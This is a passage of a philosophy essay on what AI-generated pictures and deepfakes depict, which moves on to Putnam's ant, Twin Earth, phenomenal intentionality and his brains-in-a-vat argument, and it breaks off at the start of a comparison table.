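A case like the statesman picture could really occur. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the words "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's character Mario. Of the 50 well-known characters tested, one model produced about 60% when given their names and about 48% when given descriptions of around 60 words that left the names out. The most effective keywords were those that often appeared beside the character's name in training captions. *Position* (2024) reports a similar result for a real person, Michael Jackson, but its prompt mentioned the Moonwalk and *Thriller*, and anyone who writes that presumably has Jackson in mind. "Plumber" fits many people, so the Mario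 result is better evidence that a likeness can appear without anyone asking for it.

Captions probably pair "wartime", "statesman" and "cigar" with Churchill often enough to have the same effect. Viewers can then see him in the statesman picture, as Newall sees a friend in the Pontormo portrait, but on the maker's-intention standard the picture isn't of him.

A model trained on thousands of images of Churchill might produce his face without being asked for it. A model trained without a single image of him might also produce his likeness if it happened to blend other men's features in the right way. *MagicNaming* (2024) reports that mixing the numerical codes for celebrities' identities can generate fictional characters. In this second case, the causal standard would also imply that the picture is not of Churchill. This is probably the closest an image generator can come to the case of the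 ant. The two still differ, because photographs of human faces would explain why the picture shows a face, whereas no face explains the shape of the ant's track.

Real training data may mix photographs of Churchill with pictures of statues, cartoons, and actors made up to look like him. A causal standard therefore needs a threshold for how much of the generated face must come from Churchill himself, and no threshold is obvious.

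### Does the picture depend on what the user believes?

In *Generative AI and photographic transparency* (2023), the philosopher P. D. Magnus compares AI-generated pictures with photographs. Magnus starts from Kendall Walton's claim that people who look at a photograph of Abraham Lincoln literally see Lincoln, while people who look at a painting of him do not. Walton's reason is that a photograph, unlike a painting, depends on how Lincoln looked even if we hold its maker's beliefs fixed.

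Magnus asked Stable Diffusion for Lincoln in a funny hat and took the first result. The face looked like Lincoln's, but its features did not depend on what Magnus or the programmers believed about Lincoln, since the programmers' relevant beliefs were about algorithms and data. Magnus argues that if Lincoln had lost his nose as a boy, the photographs in the training data would have shown this and the generated nose would have looked different.

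So far, the generated picture of Lincoln has been classed with photographs, but Magnus thinks it differs from them on Walton's second condition, which concerns the mistakes people are prone to make. Someone reading a description may confuse a house with a horse, because the words are alike. Someone looking at a house, or at a photograph of one, is more likely to confuse it with a barn. Image generators are prone to both kinds of mistake. When Magnus typed "Ehbruham Lynkon", the generator produced a man who did not look much like Lincoln. In a blog post, *AI can't let me see Karl Marx*, he describes what another system produced from "karl marks": a street scene, a jar of ointment, a bird on a door knob and a scruffy man in glasses.

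If a language model rewrites the prompt first, it may well correct the spelling. The system could still confuse two people who share a name, which a camera cannot do.

Magnus sets aside the question of what generated pictures depict, and his argument doesn't settle it. A user who has no idea what Lincoln looked like can still choose him as the subject by typing his name. The user's intention can then determine that the picture is of Lincoln, even though the face doesn't depend on what the user believes Lincoln looked like. Magnus came closer to eliminativism in an earlier post, *Can AI let me see Karl Marx* (2022), where he suggested that a photograph is *of* Marx, a painting is *about* Marx, and a generated image merely resembles Marx and "evokes him without invoking him". He added that he wasn't sure he was happy with this.

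### Deepfakes and control

Deepfakes seem to be the strongest case for the maker's-intention standard. Cavedon-Taylor, in *Deepfakes*, describes them as extremely realistic audio or video whose makers train an algorithm on thousands of recordings of a person or object, to create new recordings of that subject or alter existing ones. Pierini (2023), in *Deepfakes and depiction*, argues that a deepfake depicts its subject only insofar as its creator intends it to, because the creator has about as much control over it as someone drawing or painting. Pierini, like Newall, holds that what a genuine photograph or video depicts depends on what the camera recorded.

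In March 2022, for example, a faked video circulated in which President Zelenskyy appeared to tell Ukrainian troops to stand down. On Pierini's account, the video depicts Zelenskyy giving that order because its makers meant it to, although no camera recorded it. Viewers were liable to misread it because it looked like a recording, which depicts what was in front of the camera rather than what its makers intended. Hyska, in *The politics of past and future*, similarly distinguishes showing from telling. If you draw a man with red hair to convince me that his hair is red, your drawing is evidence only because it reveals what you want me to believe. A photograph can give me evidence that doesn't depend on my trusting you.

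What a deepfake depicts can depend on whether intention or causal origin decides it. Someone might try to make a deepfake of Churchill but mistakenly train the algorithm on film of an actor playing him. The result depicts Churchill on Pierini's account, provided that viewers can see him in it, but it depicts the actor on a causal standard. The comparison with painting supports Pierini's account here, since a painter can hire a look-alike to sit and still produce a portrait of Churchill.

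Pierini extends these claims to pictures from prompt-based systems such as DALL-E. They are harder to defend there because the user who typed "a stout wartime statesman" wasn't aiming at anyone in particular, whereas the maker of a deepfake, as Cavedon-Taylor describes it, is already aiming at a particular subject.

The comparison with drawing is also doubtful. In *Growing the Image*, Young and Terrone (2024) compare users of the image generator Midjourney to gardeners. A gardener decides to plant sunflowers, waits to see what comes up, and prunes. A user can ask for a tall sunflower and revise the prompt, but can't set the flower's exact size and shape as a painter can. Tools for editing part of a picture give users more control, but still less than a painter has.

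Choosing a subject takes much less control than composing a picture, so a user's rough control is probably enough to make the speech picture a picture of Churchill. Its details are harder to explain. Suppose Churchill appears with a watch chain that the user never thought about. Anyone can see the chain, but nobody intended it, and no camera recorded him wearing it at that speech, because the speech never happened. Neither standard readily explains why the picture shows a watch chain. This fits the broader argument in *Deep Learning and Synthetic Media* (Millière 2022) that media of this kind challenge the traditional ways of classifying pictures and recordings.

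### Masotti's counterexamples

According to Masotti, AI-generated images are strong counterexamples to the maker's-intention standard, because they depict something although their maker had no relevant intention. The statesman picture is a counterexample if it depicts Churchill, but a defender of the standard can deny that it does.

The case is harder when two people share a name. An American novelist born in 1871 was also called Winston Churchill. A user who asks for a picture of Winston Churchill, meaning the novelist, will probably get one that looks like the prime minister. Under Newall's two-part definition, the picture depicts neither man, because viewers can't see the novelist in it and the user did not intend them to see the prime minister, yet most people would surely call it a picture of the wrong Churchill.

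Masotti thinks there are three ways to respond, and he finds problems with all of them: adopt a theory of depiction that doesn't rely on intention, find a different intention to rely on, or accept that synthetic images depict nothing.

He argues that theories that leave out intention still face serious counterexamples from synthetic images, as well as their older problems. For example, if a user asks for an old fisherman, photographs of thousands of men may contribute to the face. A causal standard then seems to imply that the picture depicts all of these men or none of them, but viewers take it to show one fisherman, who doesn't exist. Resemblance alone would be no better as a standard, because the unprompted picture would then depict Churchill even if the likeness were a coincidence.

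### Whose intention could count?

Masotti also doubts that any other account based on intention is plausible. Besides the user, the obvious people whose intentions might count are the developer, the people behind the training data, and whoever selects the finished picture.

Hopkins's appeal to the camera designer could be extended to the developer of an image generator, who might intend each picture to show whatever its prompt describes. This would help with a user who pastes in a name without recognising it, but not with an empty prompt, which describes nothing. Developers also sometimes try to block pictures that their generator still produces. When He and colleagues tested DALL-E 3, it refused prompts that named Mario but could still produce him from descriptions that left out the name. If the developer's intention set the standard, those pictures would not show Mario. Mario is fictional,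 so nothing can represent him in Putnam's narrow sense, but the same problem would arise if a developer tried and failed to block likenesses of a living politician.

The photographers whose work is in the training data intended to make pictures of Churchill, but not this picture. They contributed to it by supplying images, and a causal standard already counts that contribution. Caption writers had a different role, connecting his face with his name. When a reader of the 2022 blog post pointed out how much the system depended on human labels, the reply was that any aboutness is "provided at the edges by human language and intention". But the labelling is rough, and Verma and colleagues found that, on average, only 60% of images contained the person or style mentioned in their captions. The caption writers also had no intention about this picture, because it did not exist when they wrote the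 captions.

Selecting a picture is a more promising way for a user to make it represent someone. When Magnus wrote that post, Midjourney typically offered four pictures, and the user chose one to keep or develop. If the user who asked for a stout statesman notices that one of the four looks like Churchill and posts it as a picture of him, the user does what the walker did by framing the ant's line. Magnus objects that photographers also choose a few shots from many, and that this doesn't turn photography into painting. But a photograph has a standard of correctness before anyone selects it, whereas the statesman picture may have no standard of correctness as a picture of Churchill until somebody presents it as one.

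Selection can't explain why a picture that nobody has looked at depicts someone. In the experiment by Verma and colleagues, each model made 400,000 pictures, 1,000 for each of 400 politicians, and software compared them with training images. Probably nobody looked at every generated picture. If an unseen picture depicts a politician, that must be because of the prompt or the training photographs.

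### Saying that they depict nobody

Eliminativism avoids these problems, since eliminativists don't have to explain whom a generated picture depicts. Masotti objects that the view has counterintuitive implications, including for our ethical practices. Kirkpatrick (2026), for instance, holds that deepfakes can be wrongful even when they cause no harm. A natural explanation is that a deepfake wrongs the person it depicts, but on the eliminativist view it depicts no one. An eliminativist could reply that the wrong lies in using someone's likeness without permission, which doesn't require depiction.

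An eliminativist also has to explain what these pictures are. One possibility, proposed in *Hypothetical Images* (2026), is that each is a plausible example, inferred from a dataset, of an image that might exist. The speech picture would then be something like a guess at how a photograph of Churchill making a speech would look. But it is hard to say what the guess is about without mentioning Churchill, so some link between the picture and the man seems to remain.

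If a walker can make a cast of the ant's line into a picture of Churchill by framing it, an eliminativist has to explain why a user can't do the same with a generated face.

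## The spilled-paint tree and the man who thinks in a language he does not know

Putnam thinks we can ask what makes a mental image an image of a tree, rather than of something that merely looks like one, just as we can ask what makes a line in the sand a picture of someone. The question can seem odd when you picture a tree with your eyes shut, even if you agree that the ant's line depicts nobody. To show that it still applies, Putnam tells a series of science-fiction stories in which someone's mind contains what an ordinary thinker's mind contains, but with a different origin or without the usual ability to use it.

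### A planet without trees

Putnam imagines a planet whose people are like us except that they have never seen or imagined a tree, perhaps because nothing but mould grows there. A passing spaceship accidentally drops a picture of a tree and flies on. The people wonder whether it shows a building, a canopy or some kind of animal, and never come close to the truth. One of them then has a mental image exactly like the one Putnam has when he imagines a tree. In Putnam's view, this person's image represents only the strange object in the picture, whatever that is, and not a tree.

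Putnam raises the obvious reply that the strange object in the picture *is* a tree, and that an odd causal chain leads from real trees through the picture to the image. A child who has seen a photograph of an okapi without knowing what it is can arguably still picture an okapi.

So Putnam removes the chain in a second version of the story. The "picture" is now only a sheet on which some paint has spilled, and the spaceship comes from a planet where nobody knows about trees. The sheet is no more a picture of a tree than the ant's line is a picture of Churchill. The people who find it still have mental images just like ours, but Putnam concludes that these images don't represent a tree any more than they represent anything else.

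We can easily accept that the images aren't about trees, since trees played no part in causing them and nobody on the planet has any other connection with trees. It is harder to accept that they are about nothing in particular, because the story gives no reason to deny that someone who has such an image may still be imagining a tall brown thing with a spreading green top, much as the ant's line might show a stout man without showing Churchill.

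### Typing monkeys and a hypnotist

Putnam makes the same point about words. Monkeys hitting typewriter keys at random for millions of years might produce what looks like a perfect description of trees. He holds that the words wouldn't refer to anything, even if someone memorised them and recited them in their head without understanding them.

A critic might say that this person lacks the feeling of understanding that normally goes with thinking, so Putnam adds it. He imagines a man under hypnosis who believes he understands Japanese. Japanese words run through the man's mind with a feeling of understanding, and the illusion might even fool a Japanese telepath. But if someone interrupted the man to ask what the words meant, he would discover he couldn't say. Since he can't use the words in the right contexts or answer questions about what he "thought", Putnam concludes that he doesn't understand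 them.

Putnam then combines the stories. Neither the man nor the hypnotist has ever heard of Japanese, and the hypnotist thinks the sentences are nonsense. By coincidence, the sentences describe trees in Japanese, and the accompanying mental images come from spilled paint. Everything in the man's mind could then be qualitatively identical to what passes through the mind of a Japanese speaker thinking about trees, but none of it would refer to trees. Putnam admits that this will never happen, just as monkeys will never type *Hamlet*. His example only has to be possible, because his claim is about what reference consists in.

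He also describes the reverse case, a man who has no inner monologue and never thinks in words or images unless he is speaking aloud. The man speaks good English, gives his opinions at length when asked, and types letters and goes shopping like anyone else. Nobody would hesitate to say that he understands English.

Putnam concludes that no set of mental events constitutes understanding, because the hypnotised man could have any of them without understanding a word. He also concludes that no set of mental events is necessary for understanding, but the silent man in his example still has ordinary sense impressions and a general "feeling of understanding". The case therefore suggests that people can understand without inner words or pictures, but not without any experience.

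### Concepts as abilities

According to Putnam, if we stop our stream of thought at any point, we find words, images, sensations and feelings, but never a concept. He concludes that concepts are "signs used in a certain way". Having the concept of a tree means being able to use signs for trees appropriately, given what other people have said and what is going on.

Suppose someone hears the words "point to a tree" and pictures himself pointing to one. He may still not know what to do, even in a wood, because he doesn't realise that the picture shows what the speaker wants him to do. Having a picture doesn't guarantee the ability to act on it.

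The signs don't have to be words. Putnam imagines a mathematician for whom a blue flash expresses the whole proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer as numbers get larger. But it would do so only if the mathematician could unpack the flash into separate steps and logical connections.

Putnam calls this a very abbreviated version of an argument in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Wittgenstein supposes that a picture of a cube comes to mind when someone hears the word "cube". The picture alone doesn't determine which objects the word applies to, because there are different ways of applying the picture, and under one of them a triangular prism would fit it too. A second picture showing how to apply the first wouldn't help, for much the same reason that adding a further intention didn't help with the ant.

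On this view, people can keep their concepts while asleep because they keep their abilities. It is harder to explain why understanding sometimes seems to come in an instant. The philosopher Charles Siewert describes a friend asking him, "Did you bring the book?" He is at a loss for a moment, then realises which book she means. Putnam can accept that something happens at that moment, but he would say it amounts to understanding only if Siewert can then do things like name the book or fetch it.

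### Elms, beeches and Twin Earth

A person's abilities still don't determine what their words refer to. Putnam says he can't tell an elm from a beech, and that his concept of one is exactly the same as his concept of the other. Yet his word "elm" refers to elms and his word "beech" to beeches, so if he points to a beech and says "That's an elm", he is wrong.

If someone insists that there must be a hidden difference in his psychological state, Putnam replies with Twin Earth, an imaginary planet exactly like Earth except that people there have switched the words "elm" and "beech". His double on Twin Earth matches him molecule for molecule and has the same inner speech, sensations and dispositions, but refers to beeches when he says "elm", while Putnam refers to elms.

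Putnam explains the difference with what he calls the **division of linguistic labour**. In *Meaning and Reference* (1973), he compares a community to a factory. Some people wear gold rings, others sell them, and a few can tell whether something is gold. Everyone to whom gold matters needs the word, but most can rely on experts to identify the metal. He compares such words to a steamship, which needs a crew, rather than a hammer, which one person can use. On Saul Kripke's account of names, people also depend on earlier speakers to determine whom a name refers to.

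But experts can't explain every case. In the best-known version of Twin Earth, the liquid that people there call "water" fills the lakes, falls as rain, and looks and behaves like water, but it has a long, complicated chemical formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ. In 1750, nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam imagines a typical English speaker of the time, Oscar 1, and his counterpart on Twin Earth, Oscar 2, who has exactly the same thoughts and feelings. Putnam holds that Oscar 1's word "water" already referred to H₂O and Oscar 2's to XYZ, although scientists would have needed about fifty more years to discover the difference.

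The example is meant to show that two traditional assumptions can't both be true:

1. Knowing the meaning of a word is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state.
2. The meaning of a word determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of.

Together they imply that people in the same psychological state must use a word for the same things, and the two Oscars don't. (Human bodies are mostly water, so the Oscars can't be exact physical duplicates, but the elm example avoids this problem.)

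As lecture notes from the University of Washington point out, the argument depends on the intuition that XYZ isn't water. Someone could say instead that in 1750 the word covered both liquids, and that chemists later narrowed its meaning. Putnam replies that when a speaker explains the word by pointing to a glass and saying "This is water", they mean that water is whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass. The speaker would withdraw the explanation if the glass turned out to contain gin. It may take a lot of science to find out whether something else is the same liquid, so an English speaker in 1750 who called XYZ "water" would have been mistaken.

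Putnam distinguishes two ways to understand "This is water". They differ in how they treat other possible worlds, meaning other ways things could have been. For every possible world W and everything x in W:

(1′) x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as what "this" refers to in W.

(2′) x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as what "this" refers to in the actual world.

According to (1′), XYZ would be water in a world where it filled the glass. According to (2′), the liquid in the actual glass determines what counts as water in every world, so if the glass contains H₂O, XYZ isn't water in any world. Putnam thinks speakers intend (2′).

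**Externalism** is the view that what words or thoughts are about depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Putnam's slogan was "Cut the pie any way you like, 'meanings' just ain't in the head!" The view is now so widespread that the philosopher Sarah Sawyer said in the New Statesman (2025), "We're all externalists now." Some still reject it, and many who accept it about reference don't accept it about everything in the mind.

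### Searle and McDowell

The American philosopher John Searle called the original intentionality of mental states *intrinsic*, meaning that they have it by their own nature. In a passage from *Intentionality* (1983) quoted in Richard Rorty's review, Searle argued that causal connections with the world matter only through their effects on the brain. He wrote that internalism had to be right "because there isn't anything else to do the job".

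In the interview *Searle on externalism* (2012), Searle accepts that Twin Earth refutes the idea that "water" means a checklist of features, such as being clear, colourless and tasteless. But he thinks speakers can have a better definition in their heads: water is any substance that is the same liquid as whatever is causing *this* visual experience. Both Oscars can think this, but each refers to his own experience. H₂O causes one experience and XYZ causes the other, so the same kind of thought picks out different liquids.

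Wenzel (2004), in *Where After All Are the Meanings?*, defends Searle with the example of a man whose girlfriend is secretly replaced by a perfect copy. He wouldn't notice, but if he found out, he would ask what had happened to the real one. Wenzel concludes that the man had meant the real one all along, even when he couldn't tell her from the copy.

Putnam could accept that the man has a condition in mind. But which woman meets it depends on whom he fell in love with, and a double with a different past would mean someone else. Searle and Putnam can therefore agree about what each thinker refers to but disagree about whether what is in his head is enough to determine it.

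Searle also objects to the elm example, in an argument that Gajewski sets out. If the extensions of "elm" and "beech" don't overlap, no elm is a beech. Putnam knows this, and the knowledge is conceptual, so his concepts of the two trees can't be exactly the same. This is a fair correction, but it doesn't explain why "elm" refers to elms, since Putnam's double also knows that no elm is a beech and uses "elm" for beeches.

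Searle wouldn't necessarily disagree with Putnam about the spilled paint. On his account, people looking at the sheet see whatever causes their experience, which is paint and not a tree. He also wouldn't say that the hypnotised man understands Japanese, since his Chinese room argument concerns a man who handles symbols without understanding them. He disagrees with Putnam about what is missing in these cases.

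*Putnam on Mind and Meaning* (McDowell, 1992) raises a different objection. McDowell accepts that meanings aren't in the head, but also thinks that knowing a meaning is a state of mind. Putnam's argument assumes that psychological states are "narrow", meaning that being in one implies nothing about a person's surroundings. Many ordinary psychological descriptions aren't like this. Being jealous of someone, for example, requires that person to exist. McDowell concludes that the mind isn't in the head either, by which he means that we shouldn't think of it as an organ at all, not even an immaterial one located somewhere else.

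If McDowell is right, it is a mistake to start with a mental item that is complete in itself and then ask what connects it to trees. His view would undermine Putnam's comparison with the ant's line, but it wouldn't support the internalists, because having a thought about trees would already involve the thinker's relations to the world.

### Experience that is about things by its nature

Other philosophers argue that conscious experience provides a kind of intentionality, called **phenomenal intentionality**, that doesn't depend on the outside world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016, revised May 2026) describes the theory as increasingly one of the main approaches to intentionality. In the theory's usual form, all other intentionality depends at least partly on phenomenal intentionality.

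The American philosopher Brian Loar combines this idea with externalism about reference. In *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content*, he imagines looking at a series of indistinguishable lemons and thinking "that's yellow" about each. He then learns that some of them were hallucinations. Only his thoughts about the real lemons referred to something, but all the lemons seemed to be presented in the same way. Loar calls what the experiences have in common "directedness", meaning that each one *purports* to refer to a particular object, whether or not there is one.

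Loar thinks externalists go wrong by assuming that a thought can be about something only if at least part of it refers. They argue that even a hallucinated lemon seems yellow, so the thought must refer to yellowness, which requires a connection with the world. Loar agrees that referring to a property requires this connection, but he thinks a thought can purport to refer to a property without succeeding. He concludes that an isolated brain exactly like his own could share the intentional features of his thoughts without sharing their references.

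Horgan and Tienson (2002) make the stronger claim that experience alone can determine what it would take for that experience to be accurate. They imagine a "phenomenal duplicate" of you, a creature whose experience has always been exactly like yours, whatever its surroundings. If you have the experience of seeing a picture hanging crooked, so does your duplicate, and in both cases the experience is accurate only if there is a picture there and it is crooked. On their view, the environment determines which picture, if any, the experience is about. They take Putnam to have shown only that some meaning is not in the head.

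Horgan and Tienson think this applies to thoughts as well as perceptions. "Visiting relatives can be boring" can be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay. The words sound the same either way, but they say that hearing them with one meaning feels different from hearing them with the other. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel gives a more elaborate example, in which two languages share all their words, but the same report describes a distant war in one and tells a children's bedtime story in the other. He argues that speakers of the two languages would have different experiences on hearing the report because they would understand it differently.

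Kriegel also argues that people can think about Bigfoot, but nobody can stand in a relation to something that doesn't exist. He concludes that representing something can't consist in being related to it. Instead, representing Bigfoot is being in a certain kind of state, which he suggests is a kind of experience. Putnam uses "represent" in a narrow sense that excludes thoughts about things that don't exist.

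### Does the argument beg the question?

Loar can agree with Putnam that the image from the spilled paint doesn't refer to trees, and still say that it purports to show something. Horgan and Tienson can also agree, because they say that an experience determines a thought's content only against a rich background of other actual and possible experiences. The person on the treeless planet shares only one image with us, so he isn't a duplicate of anyone on Earth.

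The hypnotised man is a more difficult case. Putnam stipulates that the man's experience is just like that of a Japanese speaker thinking about trees. But Horgan and Tienson hold that understanding a sentence involves experiencing it as having a particular meaning. If the man has only a general feeling of understanding, his experience differs from the speaker's. If it is the same, and he has enough other experience to support it, in their view he is thinking about trees, even if he can't explain his thought a minute later. Putnam says he can easily imagine the man having the same experience and understanding nothing, but his opponents can deny that he has imagined this correctly.

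So Putnam begs the question if he is arguing that no experience is about anything by its nature, because he assumes that we can separate a thought from what it is about, which Ludwig doubted. In *Transparent Experience and the Availability of Qualia*, Loar rejects a similar view of qualia, the felt qualities of experience. On that view, qualia are like paint on canvas, which we can identify without considering what it represents. Loar argues that we can't separate a visual experience in this way from its seeming to show us objects.

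Putnam doesn't beg the question against Loar if he is arguing only that experience alone can't determine *reference* to trees, because Loar accepts this. Some defenders of phenomenal intentionality, such as Katalin Farkas and David Pitt, don't accept it, and think Loar concedes too much to externalism. They have to explain the two Oscars differently, for instance by saying that the Oscars' thoughts have the same content but are true or false of different surroundings.

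Putnam's supporters can also point out that people are often wrong about whether they understand something. A student may feel sure she has followed a proof and then find she can't explain the second line. And not everyone has the experiences that Horgan and Tienson describe. Wilson (2003), in *Intentionality and Phenomenology*, reports thinking that George Bush was president and having images and sounds from one of Bush's speeches. When he had the same thought again after a short break, he noticed nothing distinctive. Bailey and Richards (2013) argue that Horgan and Tienson haven't shown that experience and content vary together closely enough for one to determine the other. Other critics say that the two readings of "Visiting relatives can be boring" feel different only because they bring different images to mind.

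Horgan and Tienson also claim that experience can settle questions about reference that the use of words leaves open. Quine argued that nothing in people's behaviour shows whether a word refers to rabbits or to undetached parts of rabbits, since wherever there is one there is the other. Horgan and Tienson reply that thinking about rabbits feels different from thinking about rabbit parts. If they are right, Putnam's account of concepts as abilities is incomplete. But their argument works only if all the physical facts leave the question open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this would commit the argument's defenders to dualism about consciousness, which many philosophers would rather avoid.

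### Is "magical" a fair description?

Loar's view isn't magical in Putnam's sense, because directedness doesn't necessarily connect an experience with any particular thing. Loar leaves reference to causal and social relations. So he doesn't need a "noetic ray" that comes out of the mind and picks out an object, an idea Putnam later mocked, according to *External Reference and Residual Magic*.

The label is also unfair to some internalists about reference itself. Loar points out that the word "and" doesn't need a causal connection with anything. It means what it does because of its role in reasoning, and all there is to say about its reference is that "P and Q" is true if and only if P and Q. An internalist could try to explain concepts such as *between* and *cause* in the same way. Loar doubts this works for spatial concepts, because they depend partly on pointing to things we see and touch.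 But he thinks an internalist who tries it isn't appealing to magic, although some dualists may be.

Searle's view is harder to classify. Wenzel notes that Michael Devitt called it magic, because the mind seems to secure its own connection with the liquid. Searle could reply that the liquid has to cause the experience, so the connection depends on causes. But he still needs to explain how a brain state comes to be about *itself* and its cause, and calling this intrinsic doesn't explain it.

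Horgan and Tienson's view comes closer to Putnam's definition. They hold that the experience of seeming to see a crooked picture, whatever its causes, can be accurate only if there is a crooked picture. This seems to connect the experience with the property of being crooked, though not with any particular picture. Putnam can ask how an experience could be connected with that property if nothing crooked had ever affected the person who had it. The philosopher Walter Ott raises a similar problem for most versions of the theory, and suggests that experiences connect us with the world by resembling it. That would bring back the problem of the ant's line, which resembled Churchill without being about him.

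## Brains in a vat

In Putnam's stories about spilled paint and hypnosis, an image or a string of words goes through someone's mind without being about trees. His best-known case extends this to an entire mental life. He imagines brains in a vat whose experiences have always been exactly like ours, and argues that they couldn't refer to trees, or even to the vat. If he is right, we can know that we aren't brains in a vat.

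### A universe with no scientist

In the usual version, an evil scientist removes your brain, keeps it alive in a vat of nutrients and connects its nerve endings to a computer. The computer sends the signals your eyes, ears and skin would have sent, so everything seems normal. Philosophers use the story to argue for scepticism, as Descartes used his deceiving demon. If you know that you have a body, you can work out that you aren't a bodiless brain in a vat. But your experience would be the same either way, so it seems you can't know that you aren't one, and therefore can't know that you have a body.

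In Putnam's version, all sentient beings are brains in a vat and always have been. The automatic machinery that looks after the brains came into existence by chance, and no scientist runs it. It gives the brains a shared hallucination, so when one of them tries to speak, the machinery makes another "hear" the words.

Removing the scientist matters because a brain could have picked up the word "tree" from a scientist who had seen trees, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The British philosopher Crispin Wright (1992) adds in *On Putnam's Proof That We Are Not Brains-in-a-Vat* that a scientist might choose to feed the brain mostly true information. Putnam's version, which has no scientist, is inconsistent with almost everything we believe about the physical world.

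Putnam accepts that these brains are conscious and intelligent. They receive sensory signals and try to move, unlike the conversation machine he compares them with, which only receives and produces words. But he says their whole system of sensations, words and attempted movements has "no more connection to trees than the ant's curve has to Winston Churchill".

### Why "We are brains in a vat" comes out false

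Putnam's argument has two premises. The first is that magical theories of reference are wrong about thoughts as well as marks. The second, the **causal constraint**, is that people can refer to a thing only if they have a suitable causal connection with it, or with things in terms of which they can describe it.

1. Suppose that we are brains in a vat of Putnam's kind.
2. Then our word "vat" has no suitable causal connection with real vats.
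3. So "vat" doesn't refer to real vats, and the experiences that go with the word can't make it refer to them by magic.
4. At most, "vat" refers to something in the hallucination or the computer.
5. "We are brains in a vat" therefore says, if it says anything, that we are in a vat of that other sort, and we aren't.
6. So if we are brains in a vat, the sentence "We are brains in a vat" is false.

One objection to step 2 is that the vat keeps the brains alive and so helps to cause everything they say. Putnam replies that the vat helps to cause all their words equally, so nothing connects vats with the word "vat" in particular.

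Putnam calls the brains' language "vat-English" and suggests three things that "vat" might refer to in it. One is vats "in the image", the vats that the brains seem to see. The sentence "We are brains in a vat" is then false, because the brains seem to themselves to have bodies and live outside vats. "Vat" might also refer to features of the computer program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* gives the philosopher Anthony Brueckner's explanation of why the sentence is false in that case too: a brain isn't one program feature located inside another.

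The remaining suggestion is that the brains' words refer to the electronic impulses that cause their experiences. It is then less clear that "We are brains in a vat" is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if the sentence is true in vat-English whenever the brains are in a certain electronic state, they might well be in that state.

Ludwig raises the possibility that when the brains say "We are people in the world", they are truly saying that they are brains in a vat. If the brains affect one another through the computer, their word "people" is causally connected to brains, and their word "world" to the vat. Only a difference in how they use the words could rule out this translation.

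Even if every step is right, step 6 isn't the conclusion Putnam wants. As Ludwig explains, its first half is in English, but the sentence said to be false is in vat-English. That a sentence is false in vat-English doesn't tell us whether we are brains in a vat in the English sense. Ludwig prefers another version that Putnam also suggests, which compares the hypothesis with "I do not exist". Neither can be true when someone thinks it. The brains could never form the thought that they are in a vat. We can form that thought about ourselves, so we are not such brains.

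### Wright's reconstruction

Wright makes this version explicit. He calls the brains' language "BIVese", from "brain in a vat". He also says that a language "disquotes" if its speakers can state what a meaningful word refers to by repeating the word without quotation marks, as in "'Snow' refers to snow". His argument has seven lines:

1. My language disquotes.
2. The words "brain in a vat" don't refer to brains in a vat in BIVese.
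3. The words "brain in a vat" have a meaning in my language.
4. So in my language they refer to brains in a vat (from 1 and 3).
5. So my language is not BIVese (from 2 and 4).
6. If I am a brain in a vat, my language, if I have one, is BIVese.
7. So I am not a brain in a vat.

Only line 2 depends on the causal constraint. Wright stresses that this constraint is much weaker than a causal theory of reference, which would have to say which causal relation makes a word refer to a thing. The argument doesn't depend on what, if anything, the words of BIVese refer to, so the problem about electronic impulses doesn't arise.

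The argument works only in the first person. Suppose Wright is a brain in a vat, and you try to prove that he isn't by replacing "my language" with "Wright's language". You know that his language disquotes, but you can infer from this only that he could truly say "'Brain in a vat' refers to brains in a vat", not what he would mean by those words.

Wright answers the objection that I can't assert line 4 either until I know which language I am speaking. He replies that people can know that "the Scarlet Pimpernel" refers to the Scarlet Pimpernel without knowing who he is. Similarly, I can use my own word to say what it refers to, even if I can't say which facts about my surroundings gave it that reference.

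Bob Hale objected to line 2 instead. When anyone says "brain in a vat", the phrase refers to whatever that speaker calls brains in a vat, so a speaker of BIVese who uttered line 2 would be contradicting line 1. Only someone who isn't a brain in a vat can truly assert line 2, and Hale concluded that the argument is circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a powerful objection. But the premises of any valid argument can all be true only if its conclusion is true, so this alone can't make an argument circular. It matters more whether someone undecided about the conclusion could have good reason to accept the premises.

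Thorpe and Wright, in *Putnam's Proof Revisited*, examine this question using a shorter version of the proof:

1. If you were in the vat scenario, you could not refer to brains in vats.
2. You can refer to brains in vats.
3. So you are not in the vat scenario.

They compare it with an argument that plainly fails. A zoologist with malaria sees what looks like a huge jaguar on a sandbank and thinks, "That cat really is a magnificent specimen." Some philosophers hold that a thought of this kind exists only if there is a real cat for it to be about. But the zoologist can't use this theory to prove that the jaguar isn't a hallucination, because anyone who accepts the theory and suspects a hallucination should also suspect that they haven't had the thought.

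If the vat scenario gave us the same reason to doubt that we can refer to brains in vats, the proof would fail in the same way. Thorpe and Wright think it gives us no such reason, if the brains can have thoughts of some kind. The sceptic is challenging our knowledge of the world, not our ability to think, so we can keep assuming that we have the concepts we seem to have. But they admit that this concerns what the sceptic is entitled to challenge and is not positive evidence for the second premise. They therefore judge the charge of begging the question "Not Proven", a verdict taken from Scottish law.

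The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a way to avoid relying on that premise. The sceptic's argument starts by claiming that you know that having a body rules out being a brain in a vat. Knowing this requires the concept of a brain in a vat, and by the causal constraint, no brain in Putnam's vat has that concept. So the sceptic's first premise, which you don't have to assert yourself, implies that you aren't one of those brains.

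Someone worrying alone about being a brain in a vat can reason similarly. If you understand Putnam's scenario and the causal constraint is true, you aren't in it, and if you don't understand the scenario, you have nothing definite to worry about.

### Does the ant support the causal constraint?

All these versions rely on the causal constraint, and Putnam uses the ant to prepare his readers for it. Ludwig describes Putnam's reasoning as an inference from a series of examples to what best explains them. In each example, a mark or thought has little or no causal contact with what it seems to be about. We judge that it doesn't refer to that thing, and the lack of contact seems a natural explanation.

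The ant, however, has no intention to draw Churchill and no knowledge of him, as well as no causal contact with him. The table compares the ant with other cases from Putnam.

| Case | Relevant intention? | Knowledge of the thing? | Causal contact? | Represents it? |
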